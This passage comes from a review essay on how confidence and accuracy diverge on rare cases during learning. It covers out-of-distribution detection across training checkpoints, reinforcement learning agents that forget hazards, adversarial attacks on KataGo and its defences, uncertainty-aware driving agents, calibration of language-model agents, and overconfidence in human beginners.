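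The consistency of this result supports the explanation, but the test has two weaknesses. With DenseNet-101 on CIFAR-10, FPR95 was between 53% and 60% even after training on typical images, while the fully trained network averaged 43% in the main experiments. Training on a few hundred images seems to harm detection whether or not they are typical. High-loss images also change the weights more than images the network already gets right, so the size of the changes could matter more than the atypical content. A stronger test would continue training from epoch 60 on all the training images except the atypical ones, and check whether detection still declined.

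### Making a network forget atypical images

Zhu and colleagues also developed a way to recover the better detection of the middle stage from a finished network. They first switch off a small random share of its weights. Atypical images depend more on the exact weights, so the damaged network tends to get them wrong first. Its average loss on the training images, $\hat L$, becomes a target, and they fine-tune the undamaged network to minimise

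$$|L-\hat L|+\hat L,$$

where $L$ is the network's own loss. Because $\hat L$ is fixed, the result is smallest when $L$ equals it. Whenever the loss drops below the target, training pushes it back up, so the network cannot go on fitting every image perfectly. The atypical images are the easiest to lose, so the network forgets them without anyone having to list them.

A variant keeps the original weights unchanged and learns which of them to switch off during detection. Classification can still use the full network, so its accuracy does not change.

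| Network trained on | Version | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fully trained | 42.7% | 0.921 | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | After forgetting | 33.3% | 0.937 | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Variant | 30.7% | 0.940 | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fully trained | 78.5% | 0.763 | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | After forgetting | 74.1% | 0.762 | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Variant | 72.2% | 0.756 | 74.9% |

(All rows use DenseNet-101 and the energy score.)

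The method worked well on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, forgetting cost 10 points of accuracy, and AUROC did not improve even though FPR95 fell.

The benefit also depended on how much the unfamiliar images resembled the training images. For the CIFAR-10 network, forgetting reduced FPR95 from 57% to 42% on close-up photographs of textures, but left it at 55% on images from CIFAR-100, which show similar kinds of object to those in CIFAR-10. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10, forgetting raised FPR95 from 82% to 90%. Forgetting atypical examples may therefore do little to help detect rare cases that look almost familiar, which are the hardest to notice.

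Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about a separate collection of images, worked much better, reaching an FPR95 of 13.8% on CIFAR-10. Combining it with forgetting lowered the figure to 11.2%. Developers who can collect unfamiliar images for training will gain more from them than from choosing a better checkpoint.

### Why this counts against the peak claim

The network grew more confident about unfamiliar images after epoch 60, so its overconfidence on them grew too. Epoch 60 was close to the intermediate stage, if typical images stand for common cases and atypical ones for rare cases. The peak claim instead predicts that overconfidence is worst around that stage and shrinks as the network learns the rare cases.

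The overconfidence gap probably grew throughout training, even though detection was best at epoch 60. An untrained network with ten classes gives each a probability of roughly 10%, so its gap on unfamiliar images starts near 10 points. Detection could still improve at first if confidence rose faster on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. Zhu and colleagues describe the later change using energy scores rather than average confidence, so how much the gap increased is unknown.

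The pattern resembles the experiment with invented biographies, in which the language model grew more overconfident about strangers. In both cases, nothing in training corrected the unjustified confidence. The two-weight model, by contrast, was trained on the marked inputs, which eventually brought its confidence in the wrong answer back down.

If memorising atypical images caused the late increase in unjustified confidence, the claim that such confidence comes from practice on common cases is at best incomplete.

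The evidence about rare cases within the training data is weaker. At epoch 60 the network was unsure about many of the atypical images it got wrong. Looking only at a learner's mistakes usually makes it seem overconfident, so this suggests that its overconfidence on atypical images was modest at that stage. But an image can be atypical because of an odd angle or a cluttered background, without belonging to a rare group. Getting a memorised training image right is also weak evidence of how the network would handle new images that are atypical in a similar way.

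### Other studies of checkpoints

Text classifiers show a similar decline. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) tested pretrained language models at checkpoints between 1,000 and 20,000 steps of fine-tuning. Longer training made detection worse in every combination of model and detector except one, which used the Mahalanobis score. FPR95 worsened more than AUROC.

Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, found that stopping training early can also help generative models, which learn how probable different images are instead of sorting them into classes. When the model they used, Glow, is trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, it gives higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which it has never seen, than to photographs like those it trained on. They instead scored each input by how strongly one training step on it would change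 the model's weights, since unfamiliar inputs tend to cause larger changes. With this score, partly trained models mostly matched or beat fully trained ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Montazeran and Köthe suggest that the reason depends on the training images. With varied images, the difference in scores between familiar and unfamiliar inputs keeps growing during training, but it is already large enough early on to tell them apart. With simpler images, the difference shrinks during training until the scores of the two groups overlap. Glow does not choose an answer, so these results concern familiarity rather than overconfidence.

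*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025), a study of scientific prediction, found the reverse. It used a diffusion model, another kind of generative model, to estimate the joint probability of an input and its prediction. Over 500 epochs, this estimate became a steadily better guide to how wrong the prediction was. The diffusion model is trained specifically to learn what the data look like, so more training makes it a better detector. Zhu and colleagues used an image classifier, whose detection ability was a by-product that training did not reward.

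Even when a model learns what the data look like, the best checkpoint for one purpose may not be the best for another. *Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* (2026) trained a model on handwritten digits and found that the checkpoints that were best at detecting unfamiliar images were often not the best at generating digits.

Researchers disagree about whether the late stage of training makes unfamiliar inputs easier or harder for a classifier to detect. If training continues long enough, the features of all the images in a class tend to converge towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread evenly apart. This is called neural collapse. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) suggests that collapse can help detection by separating the classes clearly. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports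 that features close to collapse make unfamiliar inputs harder to separate. Both papers cite work by Haas and colleagues in support.

Comparing only two checkpoints can also mislead. *Average of Pruning* (2023) found that AUROC varied sharply between neighbouring checkpoints near the end of training, and that averaging models made it more stable. A single late checkpoint could therefore show a false decline, or hide a real one, by chance. The middle stage in *Unleashing Mask* is more convincing because it appeared in curves covering whole training runs and in several set-ups.

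### Do more accurate classifiers detect better?

An influential earlier study, *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021), seems to contradict these results. The researchers trained classifiers on some of the classes in a dataset, such as six of the ten in CIFAR-10, and tested whether they could flag images from the rest. Across three training methods and several standard datasets, the correlation between accuracy on familiar classes and AUROC for detecting unfamiliar ones was 0.95.

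Some of that correlation reflects differences between datasets. Handwritten digits, for instance, are easy both to classify and to tell apart from new digits. But among classifiers that were all trained on ImageNet, the correlation was still 0.88 when the new classes were similar to the familiar ones and 0.63 when they were less similar. Within the ResNet family of networks, it was at least 0.99 in both tests.

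Vaze and colleagues also improved the training of a small network on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Longer training, more varied images and other changes raised accuracy from 64% to 84% and AUROC from 0.70 to 0.83. Training for 600 epochs instead of 200, with the same method of varying the images, raised accuracy from 79.8% to 82.5% and AUROC from 0.766 to 0.782.

They explain the link by pointing out that a classifier trained with the standard loss on unlimited data would be perfectly calibrated, so better classifiers should have more reliable confidence estimates. But this guarantee holds only for inputs like those used in training. A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on photographs of cats and dogs and still assign a 99% probability to "dog" when shown a horse.

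Measurements during training showed that the network's features started out about the same size for familiar and unfamiliar images, then grew much more for familiar ones. Larger features generally produce larger logits, so the highest logit became a good sign of familiarity. Converting logits to probabilities removes some of this information, and detection based on confidence was noticeably worse. A network's confidence can therefore leave out useful information the network has about which inputs are unfamiliar.

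### A comparison of 56 training recipes

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested whether the link between accuracy and detection holds when only the training method changes. They took 56 networks with the same ResNet-50 design, trained on ImageNet by different methods, and combined them with 21 detectors. They tested these combinations on eight sets of unfamiliar images, ranging from objects similar to those in ImageNet to handwritten digits and synthetic patterns.

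Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, detection declined slightly as accuracy rose (−0.082). Over the whole range the correlation was 0.04, so accuracy alone barely predicted detection.

This rise and fall resembles the curve from *Unleashing Mask*, but the 56 networks are fully trained networks produced by different methods, not stages of one training run. Most of the low-accuracy networks had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. Adversarial training lowers accuracy and also reduces the differences between logits that many detectors rely on. The rise could therefore be due to the difference between adversarial and ordinary training rather than to accuracy itself.

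The decline is very small, since a rank correlation of −0.082 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks. Krumpl and colleagues report p-values far below 0.001, which such a weak correlation could not produce with 56 networks or fewer. They probably counted each combination of network, detector and test set as a separate observation, although combinations that share a network are not independent.

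The choice of detector mattered more. Some detectors, such as SCALE and ReAct, did clearly worse on the most accurate networks, while others hardly changed. Krumpl and colleagues found that the pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. Strong versions of some modern techniques, such as blending training images, narrowed the range of the highest logits and made those for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. This overlap makes detection worse, but it can happen without the network becoming more confident about unfamiliar images.

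Their results also show how higher accuracy can improve detection even if the network remains just as confident about unfamiliar images. With the highest probability as the score, AUROC was 0.907 for familiar images the networks classified correctly and 0.677 for those they got wrong. Overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by accuracy. If both stayed fixed while accuracy rose from 64% to 84%, overall AUROC would rise from 0.82 to 0.87. Rising accuracy cannot explain the whole pattern, because the rise and fall appeared in both groups of familiar images.

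### Comparing networks and comparing checkpoints

Better classifiers can be better detectors even if each classifier gets worse at detection late in its training. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Version | Accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-101 | Fully trained | 94.0% | 42.7% |
| DenseNet-101 | After forgetting | 92.8% | 33.3% |
| WRN-40-4 | Fully trained | 93.9% | 58.5% |
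| WRN-40-4 | After forgetting | 92.7% | 40.4% |

In each version, DenseNet-101 is slightly more accurate than the other network and much better at detection, but within each network, the less accurate version detects better. The differences in accuracy between the two networks are too small to show much on their own. A better-designed network may learn features that help with both tasks, while the last part of training improves classification but worsens detection.

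This is harder to reconcile with the finding that training for 600 epochs gave better detection than training for 200. Those were separate, completed runs, and the longer one also restarted its schedule of step sizes twice, so they do not show whether detection peaked partway through either run. The unfamiliar images also differed. Vaze and colleagues used new classes from the same or similar collections, and forgetting atypical images did not help detect images of that kind. The late decline may therefore mainly affect inputs that look quite different from the training images.

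### Middle layers and middle stages

Some detectors use a network's intermediate layers, the ones before the last layer. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that these layers separated unfamiliar images better than the logits did. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of pretrained image model and found that a single intermediate layer rarely beat the last layer. The results may differ partly because the second study applied the model's final step to intermediate layers, although training had fitted that step only to the last layer's output.

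Combining layers, usually three to six, worked better. For one version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, averaging the scores from selected layers lowered FPR95 from 42% to 31% across four image collections. But on one of the four, a set of scene photographs, FPR95 rose from 37% to 46%.

Every layer of a finished network has been through the whole training run, so a middle layer does not represent a middle stage of training. If memorising atypical images damages detection, it may already have changed the middle layers as well. Good detection from the sixth of twelve layers is therefore no evidence of how the network would have performed halfway through training.

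## Reinforcement learning agents and situations they rarely meet

A reinforcement learning agent collects its own training data, unlike the classifiers and language models in the previous sections, which learned from data that people had collected for them. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action, receives a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward in the long run. Its behaviour therefore determines which situations it meets often, and an agent that gets better at avoiding a hazard also encounters that hazard less.

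### Value estimates and confidence in them

Many agents learn a value estimate, $Q(s,a)$, which is the total reward they can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that produces these estimates. When a step earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It also stores each step in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so it can learn from the same experience more than once. When the buffer is full, the oldest experiences drop out.

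A high value estimate is different from high confidence in that estimate. Suppose a driving agent earns 1 for crossing a junction and −1 for crashing. A value of 0.9 for pulling out then implies a 95% chance of crossing safely. An ordinary DQN records only the value, so a forecast based on 10,000 similar crossings can look the same as one based on three. Conversely, if an agent has crashed a thousand times at one spot, its value estimate for that spot can be low and still warrant high confidence.

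Value estimates tend to be too high where an agent has little data. The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that taking the maximum of several noisy estimates favours those that are too high. If five actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 1.16. With 100 times as much data, the errors shrink tenfold and the highest estimate averages 0.12.

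An agent that is free to act can correct an overestimate by trying the action and getting less reward than it predicted, but an agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings can't. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the usual remedy, the pessimism principle, which subtracts a penalty from each value estimate. The penalty is large for actions that the recordings rarely cover.

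Pessimistic training can also make agents undervalue their actions. In *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) trained agents to control buses in a noisy simulation, using ten networks to estimate each value. When training relied on the lowest of the ten estimates, a common safeguard, the agents undervalued their actions by 673 points on average. When it used the mean instead, they overvalued their actions by 16 points and earned more reward in all three training runs. An agent's value estimates for poorly known situations can therefore be too high or too low, depending on how its designers combine the networks' estimates.

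### Forgetting a hazard by avoiding it

Suppose an agent with a replay buffer of 500,000 steps crashes once every 1,000 steps early in training. Its buffer then holds about 500 crashes, from which it can learn to stop crashing. If it does stop, the last crash leaves the buffer 500,000 steps later. After that, nothing in its training data keeps its estimated value for the dangerous action low, and updates from other situations can push it back up. Keeping every experience forever only slows this down. After 50 million steps, the 500 crashes would be one experience in 100,000.

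In the two-weight model, a steady supply of marked inputs eventually corrected the confident errors. An agent that has learned to avoid a hazard stops encountering it, so it no longer gets the examples that would correct its errors about that hazard.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, built a game called Adventure Seeker to demonstrate the problem. A player on a hill that slopes up to the right steps left or right, sometimes slipping at random. Each turn earns a reward equal to the player's height, and the game ends if the player falls off either edge. A good player only has to go left above a certain height and right below it. A DQN quickly learned to avoid the edges, but as training continued, it ended up always moving right and so fell off from time to time.

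On Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the DQN settled into a constant failure rate, although a perfect solution exists.

Lipton and colleagues' remedy was a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the last few states before it go into a "danger" buffer and the earlier ones into a "safe" buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each, so half its training examples are dangerous states even when catastrophes have become rare. The method then subtracts $\lambda F(s')$ from the agent's training target, where $F(s')$ is the fear model's output for the next state and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

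With this addition, every agent on Adventure Seeker stopped falling off within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, the method worked only when the warning period was long enough. When the fear model covered only the last five moves before a failure, it sometimes signaled danger after the pole could no longer be saved, so the researchers extended the period to 20 moves. They also tried three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. The fear model raised the score in all three, but in Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent lost lives about as often as before.

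The fear model is deliberately miscalibrated. If one state in 1,000 is dangerous but half the training examples are, a state to which the model gives a 90% probability of danger really has a probability of about 0.9%. Lipton and colleagues proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best possible behaviour enters the danger zone on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of steps, a perfect fear model lowers the average reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. On Adventure Seeker $\lambda$ was 40, so this limit is below 1, the largest loss possible, only if the best possible behaviour enters the danger zone on fewer than one step in 40.

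The researchers also tried training the ordinary DQN more often on its catastrophes, but this did not help. It should have helped if the agent failed only because it had too few reminders. Perhaps the buffer had already dropped the old catastrophes, leaving none to replay. Or perhaps, as Lipton and colleagues suspect, the agent needs to learn about the states leading up to a catastrophe as well as the catastrophe itself.

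The experiments count catastrophes but don't measure confidence, so they can't establish an overconfidence gap. They do complicate the peak claim, because an agent that collects its own data may master a hazard only temporarily, and the error can return each time examples of the hazard become rare in that data.

### KataGo's confidence in games it lost

KataGo, a program for the board game Go that is much stronger than any human in ordinary play, contains a network that estimates the probability of winning from any position. This value estimate is also a measure of the program's confidence. The network learned to make it from games KataGo played against itself, and KataGo improves on it by searching through possible continuations.

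Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo, with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large group of stones in a ring, which KataGo fails to protect until it is too late. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to play far better than the best humans, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million positions per move, it still won 72% of 50 games.

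In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed just one move before the ring was captured. It is fairer to group the games by opponent, which is known before the first move, than by result. KataGo won under 3% of its games against this attacker. If Wang and colleagues' description holds for the lost games, KataGo's average confidence for most of the game was above 95%, more than 90 percentage points above its win rate.

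KataGo's network learned to predict who would win if KataGo played both sides. If neither side noticed the weakness of a ring, the side with the ring might well go on to win, which would confirm the mistaken estimate. An agent's behaviour can also hide a hazard from it in this way. KataGo's games against itself may seldom have revealed the danger, so KataGo need not have learned about it and then forgotten it.

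KataGo's developer, David Wu, proposed that the network judges whether a group of stones is safe by a local rule that fails on some large groups. For example, the rule might follow the stones in each direction until they end, counting the features that keep the group alive. A ring has no end, so the rule could count the same features twice. Such a rule would be right for nearly every group in ordinary games, so practice on those games could leave the network confident but wrong about rare groups such as rings.

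Wu suspected that the cause was the network's convolutional design, which builds its view of the board from small neighbouring patches. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players but lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker. The convolutional design is therefore not the cause, although the network could still be using a faulty counting rule. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is training by self-play.

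### What the defences repaired

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's practice games to start from ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues tested networks trained this way. They also tried a stronger defence, with nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat that attacker.

| Go program | Attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
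|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| Same | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | New, without rings | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
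| Same | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Same | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |

Each defence worked against the attacks it was built for. In the nine-round series, KataGo usually learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time, and it kept beating all the earlier ones. But new attackers found versions of the ring that differed in size, location or the stones inside. Tseng and colleagues report that humans find these differences subtle and defend against all the versions about equally well. KataGo seems to have learned to handle the particular rings it practised on rather than what makes a ring vulnerable.

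The defences did make attacks harder. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, the separately trained attacker in the table won 4% of games against the defended program, while the original attacker had won 97% against the undefended one.

For the peak claim, this means that exposure to rare cases can remove an error on those cases but leave it in place on closely related ones. The results from KataGo's training history are less clear. Wang and colleagues found that an attack developed against the finished network also worked well on a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a much earlier one. The weakness may have developed as KataGo improved, or the early checkpoint, as a weaker player, may have made different moves and so never fallen into the trap. A different attack exploited other weaknesses in the early checkpoint.

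### Positions that an attacker went looking for

According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), an account by the research group behind the attack, such positions rarely occur in human games but a player can create them reliably. This limits what we can learn from them about rare cases that arise naturally, because an attacker searches for the position the program handles worst. If a program judged all but one of a million kinds of rare position correctly, a good enough attacker would find the exception and win nearly every game. The win rates therefore don't measure how well KataGo does on a typical rare position, or its average overconfidence gap across rare positions.

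They are still evidence that large gaps exist, and the error is not specific to one search for weaknesses. One of the researchers learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server. The original attacker, trained only on KataGo, also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong programs. Wu has said that people had noticed programs of this type misjudging ring-shaped groups before anyone trained an attacker to aim for them.

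Scientific American quotes Wu as calling strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Rare worst cases matter more when someone is trying to cause them. A system that screens for fraud faces people who search for its mistakes, while a driving agent mostly faces situations that arise by chance.

### A driving agent that detected rare events

Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, built an agent whose uncertainty did rise in rare situations. It drives a simulated car through junctions with up to four other vehicles. Instead of one network it has ten, and each estimates the value of an action as

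$$Q_k(s,a)=f_k(s,a)+\beta\,p_k(s,a).$$

Here $f_k$ is a trainable network, $p_k$ is a random prior function (a network with fixed random weights), and $\beta$ scales $p_k$. Each pair starts with different random weights and learns from its own random half of the agent's experience.

The ten estimates disagree at first because their random parts differ. Over repeated visits to a situation, training adjusts each $f_k$ until the sum matches what happened, which cancels out the random part. If each visit removes 1% of the remaining error, 95% of the original disagreement is left after five visits and 0.7% after 500. Disagreement between the networks is therefore a rough measure of how little the agent has learned about a situation.

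Hoel and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by their mean. For the agent's chosen actions, this ratio settled at about 0.04 after a million training steps and was below 0.15 in 99% of cases. They then ruled out any action with a ratio above 0.2. If no action passed, the car gave way and could brake hard.

Without this rule, the trained agent still had occasional collisions in test drives that resembled its training. In one that the researchers examined, disagreement rose sharply just before the crash, as the agent was making its mistake. The rule prevented all collisions in these drives. The researchers then made the other vehicles go at up to 20 metres per second, compared with 8 to 12 in training. In one example, the value estimates of both this agent and an ordinary DQN wrongly implied that they would get across in time, but this agent's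 ten networks disagreed enough to trigger the brakes. The rule prevented most collisions at these unfamiliar speeds.

The agent's value estimates were too high in the unfamiliar situation, but a separate measure of uncertainty gave a warning. This is evidence against the idea that mastering common cases inevitably makes an agent confident on rare ones.

However, the measure is flawed because dividing by the mean makes the ratio large whenever the expected reward is close to zero. With rewards of 1 for arriving and −1 for crashing, this happens when arriving and crashing are about equally likely. A standard deviation of 0.04 gives a ratio of 0.04 if the mean is 1, but 0.4 if the mean is 0.1. Some of the high ratio before a collision may therefore reflect a falling value estimate rather than growing disagreement. The car should brake in either case, but only growing disagreement shows that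 the agent had detected its own inexperience.

The method also depends on rare situations looking different from common ones. If a rare situation closely resembles a common one, each random part gives nearly the same output for both. Training on the common situation then also removes the differences between the networks' predictions in the rare one, and all ten can give the same wrong answer.

### Hazards that have not yet caused harm

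An agent may also have met a hazard several times without being hurt. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) examines this with a driving task. A short route passes through three hazardous squares and ends in a crash on about 27% of drives, or about 10% per square if the squares are equally dangerous. A longer route is safe. The agents plan from recordings that cover ordinary squares well but include each hazardous square only $k$ times.

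With five observations of a square, the chance that none of them was a crash is $0.9^5$, or 59%. The simplest estimate of the crash probability is then zero. (People who judge a risk from a few encounters of their own have the same problem.) Löhr and colleagues instead keep a whole range of crash probabilities that are plausible given the data. After $k$ observations without a crash, a crash probability $q$ stays in the range if

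$$(1-q)^k\ge\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how unlikely the data may be before a value is rejected. With $\alpha=0.05$, for example, the range extends to 45% after five uneventful observations and to 6% after 50.

The experiment compared three agents. The first used the simple estimate and maximised average reward. It always took the short route, even with plenty of data, because that route has the higher average reward despite the crashes. The second used the simple estimate but tried to limit its worst outcomes. It took the short route as long as the recordings contained no crashes, and avoided it once they did. The third also tried to limit its worst outcomes, but planned for the whole range of plausible crash probabilities. It never crashed, however few observations it had.

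The comparison separates two explanations that the Waymo recall did not. The first agent drove into danger because of its goals, and more accurate beliefs would not have stopped it. Only the second did so out of overconfidence, because it treated an absence of recorded crashes as proof of safety.

### Learning to be cautious

In the two driving studies, designers told the agent what to do when it was unsure or where the safe route was. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an agent could discover cautious actions for itself. The first agent saw a handwritten digit and earned 1 for naming it correctly and 0 for a wrong answer. It could also choose an eleventh action, "ask for help", which always earned 0.25. After training, the researchers showed it pictures of clothing.

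Naming a digit is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 25%. No digit is correct for a picture of clothing, yet an agent with a single network asked for help on fewer than 2% of the clothing pictures. On the rest, it acted as though one of the digits had a better than 25% chance of being correct.

The cautious version uses 2,000 networks trained on the same digits from different random starting weights. It repeatedly draws 20 of them and improves its behaviour according to whichever one predicts the least reward. All the networks predict a reward of 0.25 for asking for help, but their predictions for naming a boot "3" vary, so asking for help becomes the safer choice. This agent asked for help on 89% of clothing pictures and 68% of pictures of letters, but only 2% of new digits. Many of the letters it tried to name look like digits, such as "o" and "s".

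Those figures come from having the agent plan for one picture at a time. When it had to find behaviour that worked across all the new pictures at once, it asked for help on only 29% of the clothing pictures and 6% of the letters.

When trained on 1% of the digits, the agent showed no extra caution, apparently because it had not yet learned that asking for help earns a steady reward. With 10% it was cautious, and with all the digits it was still cautious but less so. Between 10% and all the digits, then, more practice on familiar digits went along with less caution about unfamiliar pictures, which fits the rise claim. But the agent was most cautious with the intermediate amount of data, the opposite of what the peak claim predicts. Both comparisons are only suggestive, because asking for help depends on what the agent has learned about that action as well as on its confidence in the alternatives.

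An agent that is still exploring may do better to try what it knows least about, so some methods add a bonus for uncertainty rather than subtracting a penalty as the pessimism principle does. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) develops networks for this kind of exploration that estimate both a value and the uncertainty about it. It reports practical difficulties in representing that uncertainty reliably and in passing it from one state to the next.

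*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that reaches a state it did not know existed. The new state starts with the average value of all the known ones. The proof that the agent eventually learns to act well assumes that unknown states are very likely to be worth no more than this average. The starting value is therefore deliberately optimistic, and it draws the agent into new states, where experience corrects the estimate. If the new state is a rare hazard, the agent can learn this only by being harmed, and in the proof that harm is only lost reward to be made up over many attempts.

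### Language-model agents and newer driving systems

Language models now also work as agents that carry out long tasks with tools such as web search. *Last Step Matters* (2026) asked such agents for their confidence as they worked. Their confidence averaged 77% halfway through a task and 65% at the end, but they completed only 31% of tasks. The expected calibration error was 46 points halfway and 34 at the end, almost exactly the differences between average confidence and the success rate, so nearly all of the error was overconfidence.

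The fall from 46 points to 34 happened within a task, so it isn't evidence about stages of training. It also doesn't happen with every model. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Claude models grew more overconfident as they worked through programming tasks, while most OpenAI models became somewhat better at telling which tasks they would complete.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search, which returns noisy and uncertain information, made agents severely overconfident, while tools that verify an answer kept agents' confidence closer to their actual accuracy. Finding a page on a subject may raise an agent's confidence whether or not the page answers the question. If so, overconfidence could be worst on obscure subjects, where good pages are scarce, but the paper compared kinds of tool, not common and rare subjects.

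Training can reduce this overconfidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched how its attempts turned out. On simulated household tasks, calibration error fell from 42 points to under 12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. It learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but was worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. This kind of confidence could help with rare tasks that resemble ones the agent has learned it can't do. It would help less when one unusual detail changes what the agent should do in a familiar task.

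Data on rare driving events are now easier to get. *MTR-VP* (2025) describes a collection of 4,000 driving segments that Waymo chose for their unusual events, such as a pedestrian falling off a scooter. Waymo estimates the frequency of such events in daily driving at below 0.003%. If that is a share of segments, 10,000 random segments would contain fewer than one of these on average, so a developer who checks calibration on ordinary driving could easily miss even a complete failure on such events.

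*SUPER-AD* (2025) reports high calibration errors in driving systems that plan a route directly from sensor data, including cases where a system steered off the drivable area while rating the area it entered as drivable with high confidence. *HyPlan* (2025) runs a separate set of scenes after training to correct both its planner's value estimates and the confidence in them. The quality of this correction depends on the scenes used, and a set drawn from everyday traffic would contain almost none of the rare events where the planner most needs correcting.

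## Experiments on human beginners

Psychologists can compare people's confidence with their accuracy as they learn a task, by asking how confident they are from the first attempt onwards. Sanchez and Dunning (2018), in *Overconfidence among beginners*, did this with people learning to diagnose invented "zombie diseases" from physical symptoms. Participants were not overconfident at first but became so after only a few cases.

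### A surge after a few cases

Four of Sanchez and Dunning's six studies used learning tasks of this kind. The symptoms were useful but imperfect clues, so nobody could be right every time. According to Park's *The Evolution of Cognitive Biases in Human Learning*, participants made 60 diagnoses, each time stating the probability that they were right and then immediately learning the correct answer.

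Duke's *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse* gives figures from an article by the two researchers. At the start, participants were right about 55% of the time and estimated their accuracy at 50%. After getting a few more diagnoses right, they estimated it at 73%, but their actual accuracy was still below 60%, so they had gone from slightly underconfident to overconfident by more than 13 points. Their confidence then levelled off while their accuracy slowly improved, but later their confidence began to rise again.

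Sanchez and Dunning traced the surge to theories, many of them wrong, that participants formed after very few cases. A wrong theory can easily fit the first few cases. Suppose there are two diseases and ten symptoms, and each symptom appears in half of all patients whichever disease they have. After three patients, there is a 94% chance that at least one symptom has matched the disease perfectly by chance. After ten patients, the chance is only 2%. Most false theories therefore fail within a few more cases, which fits the pause in confidence.

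This surge came too early to be the claimed peak, because participants were still getting more than 40% of their diagnoses wrong and had not mastered the common cases. The reported figures also don't separate common combinations of symptoms from rare ones. They show that a little practice can raise confidence faster than accuracy on a task as a whole.

The later part of the curve fits the peak claim only briefly. The gap between confidence and accuracy must have narrowed while confidence temporarily leveled off and accuracy improved. But Park reports that overconfidence later grew and had not started to disappear by the end of the 60 trials. Perhaps it would have shrunk after several hundred trials.

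Park also notes that confidence followed almost the same curve in all six versions of the experiment (the four originals and two repeats), including one that paid participants for accurate confidence figures, although accuracy differed between versions. Park infers that participants made little use of the feedback, and suggests that they relied instead on an innate expectation of how learning from a teacher usually goes. In Park's view, this expectation evolved when most learning came from other people.

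That theory is speculative, but the similar curves raise a problem for the rise claim. If confidence depends on the number of attempts rather than successes, practice will raise it even if the learner masters nothing. An experiment could test this by giving one group random feedback.

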